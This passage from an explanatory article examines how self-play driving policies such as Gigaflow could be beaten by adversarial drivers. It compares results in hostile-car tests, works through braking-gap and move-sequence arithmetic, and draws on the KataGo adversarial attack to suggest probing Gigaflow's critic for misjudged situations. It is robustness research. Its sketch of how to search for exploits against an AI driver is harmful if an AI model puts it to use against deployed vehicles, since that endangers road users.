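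A stronger version of the student scored 21.6 in the extreme scenes, well below the 32.5 of DrivoR, the rival fast enough to outrun some attackers. The self-play car gave way to hostile cars and often got stuck. Across all scenes, its average speed in collisions was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for DrivoR, which at equal mass means about a seventh of the kinetic energy. Its lower score therefore partly reflects safer failures, although these also mean that a hostile driver could stop the car fairly easily.

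These tests bring self-play closer to real driving than Gigaflow's did, but the training simulation still has no debris, bad weather or difficult lighting. The Tartu researchers also assumed perfect detection of surrounding objects. They consider their collision rates too high for real traffic and want to add hidden objects and detection errors before their policy drives in the city.

### From random variation to a chosen worst case

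Random variation in training prepares a driver for the range of situations it covers, and an attacker can look just outside that range. No car in Gigaflow's simulator can slow down at more than 5 m/s², for example. Suppose the policy follows another car at 15 m/s and both can brake at that rate. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a gap of 4.5 metres is enough. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² but the policy still brakes at no more than 5, the gap it needs is

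$$15 \times 0.3 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} - \frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 12.9 \text{ metres}.$$

A policy that learned to leave a gap of five or six metres could drive without a collision in the simulator and still hit the first car that brakes this hard.

Inside the range, the difficulty is that moves can be combined in so many ways. Suppose a crash happens only if a neighbouring car makes one exact sequence of moves, and the car picks at random among Gigaflow's 12 actions. If the sequence is ten moves long, which takes three seconds, the chance of the car making it is 1 in $12^{10}$, or about 1 in 62 billion. A trillion training steps would contain it about 16 times. With two more moves, the expected number falls to about 0.1, so the policy would probably never face it.

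Real weaknesses are less exact than this, since many slightly different manoeuvres would usually work. But most simulated drivers are trying to reach a destination, so they are less likely than a random driver to make a long series of harmful moves. Rewards for partial progress can lead an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to the whole sequence step by step, so it doesn't have to find it all by luck.

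Driving has an advantage over Go, where a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. A car that keeps enough distance is protected from any braking, accidental or deliberate, within the limits it allows for. If varied training teaches wide margins, it should remove many attacks at once. It cannot remove attacks that exploit a driver's reliance on other cars giving way, and the stop-line and replay tests suggest that smaller self-play drivers often rely on this.

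Gigaflow drives well in unfamiliar traffic, so an attacker would probably have to search longer to beat it than to beat the smaller drivers, but the search could still succeed. KataGo also handled almost every position it met in normal play, and an attacker still found rings of stones that its value network misjudged. An attacker could start by looking for similar errors in Gigaflow's critic. The critic detects obvious dangers, such as taking a corner too fast, so the most revealing crashes would be those that follow a situation it rated as safe.
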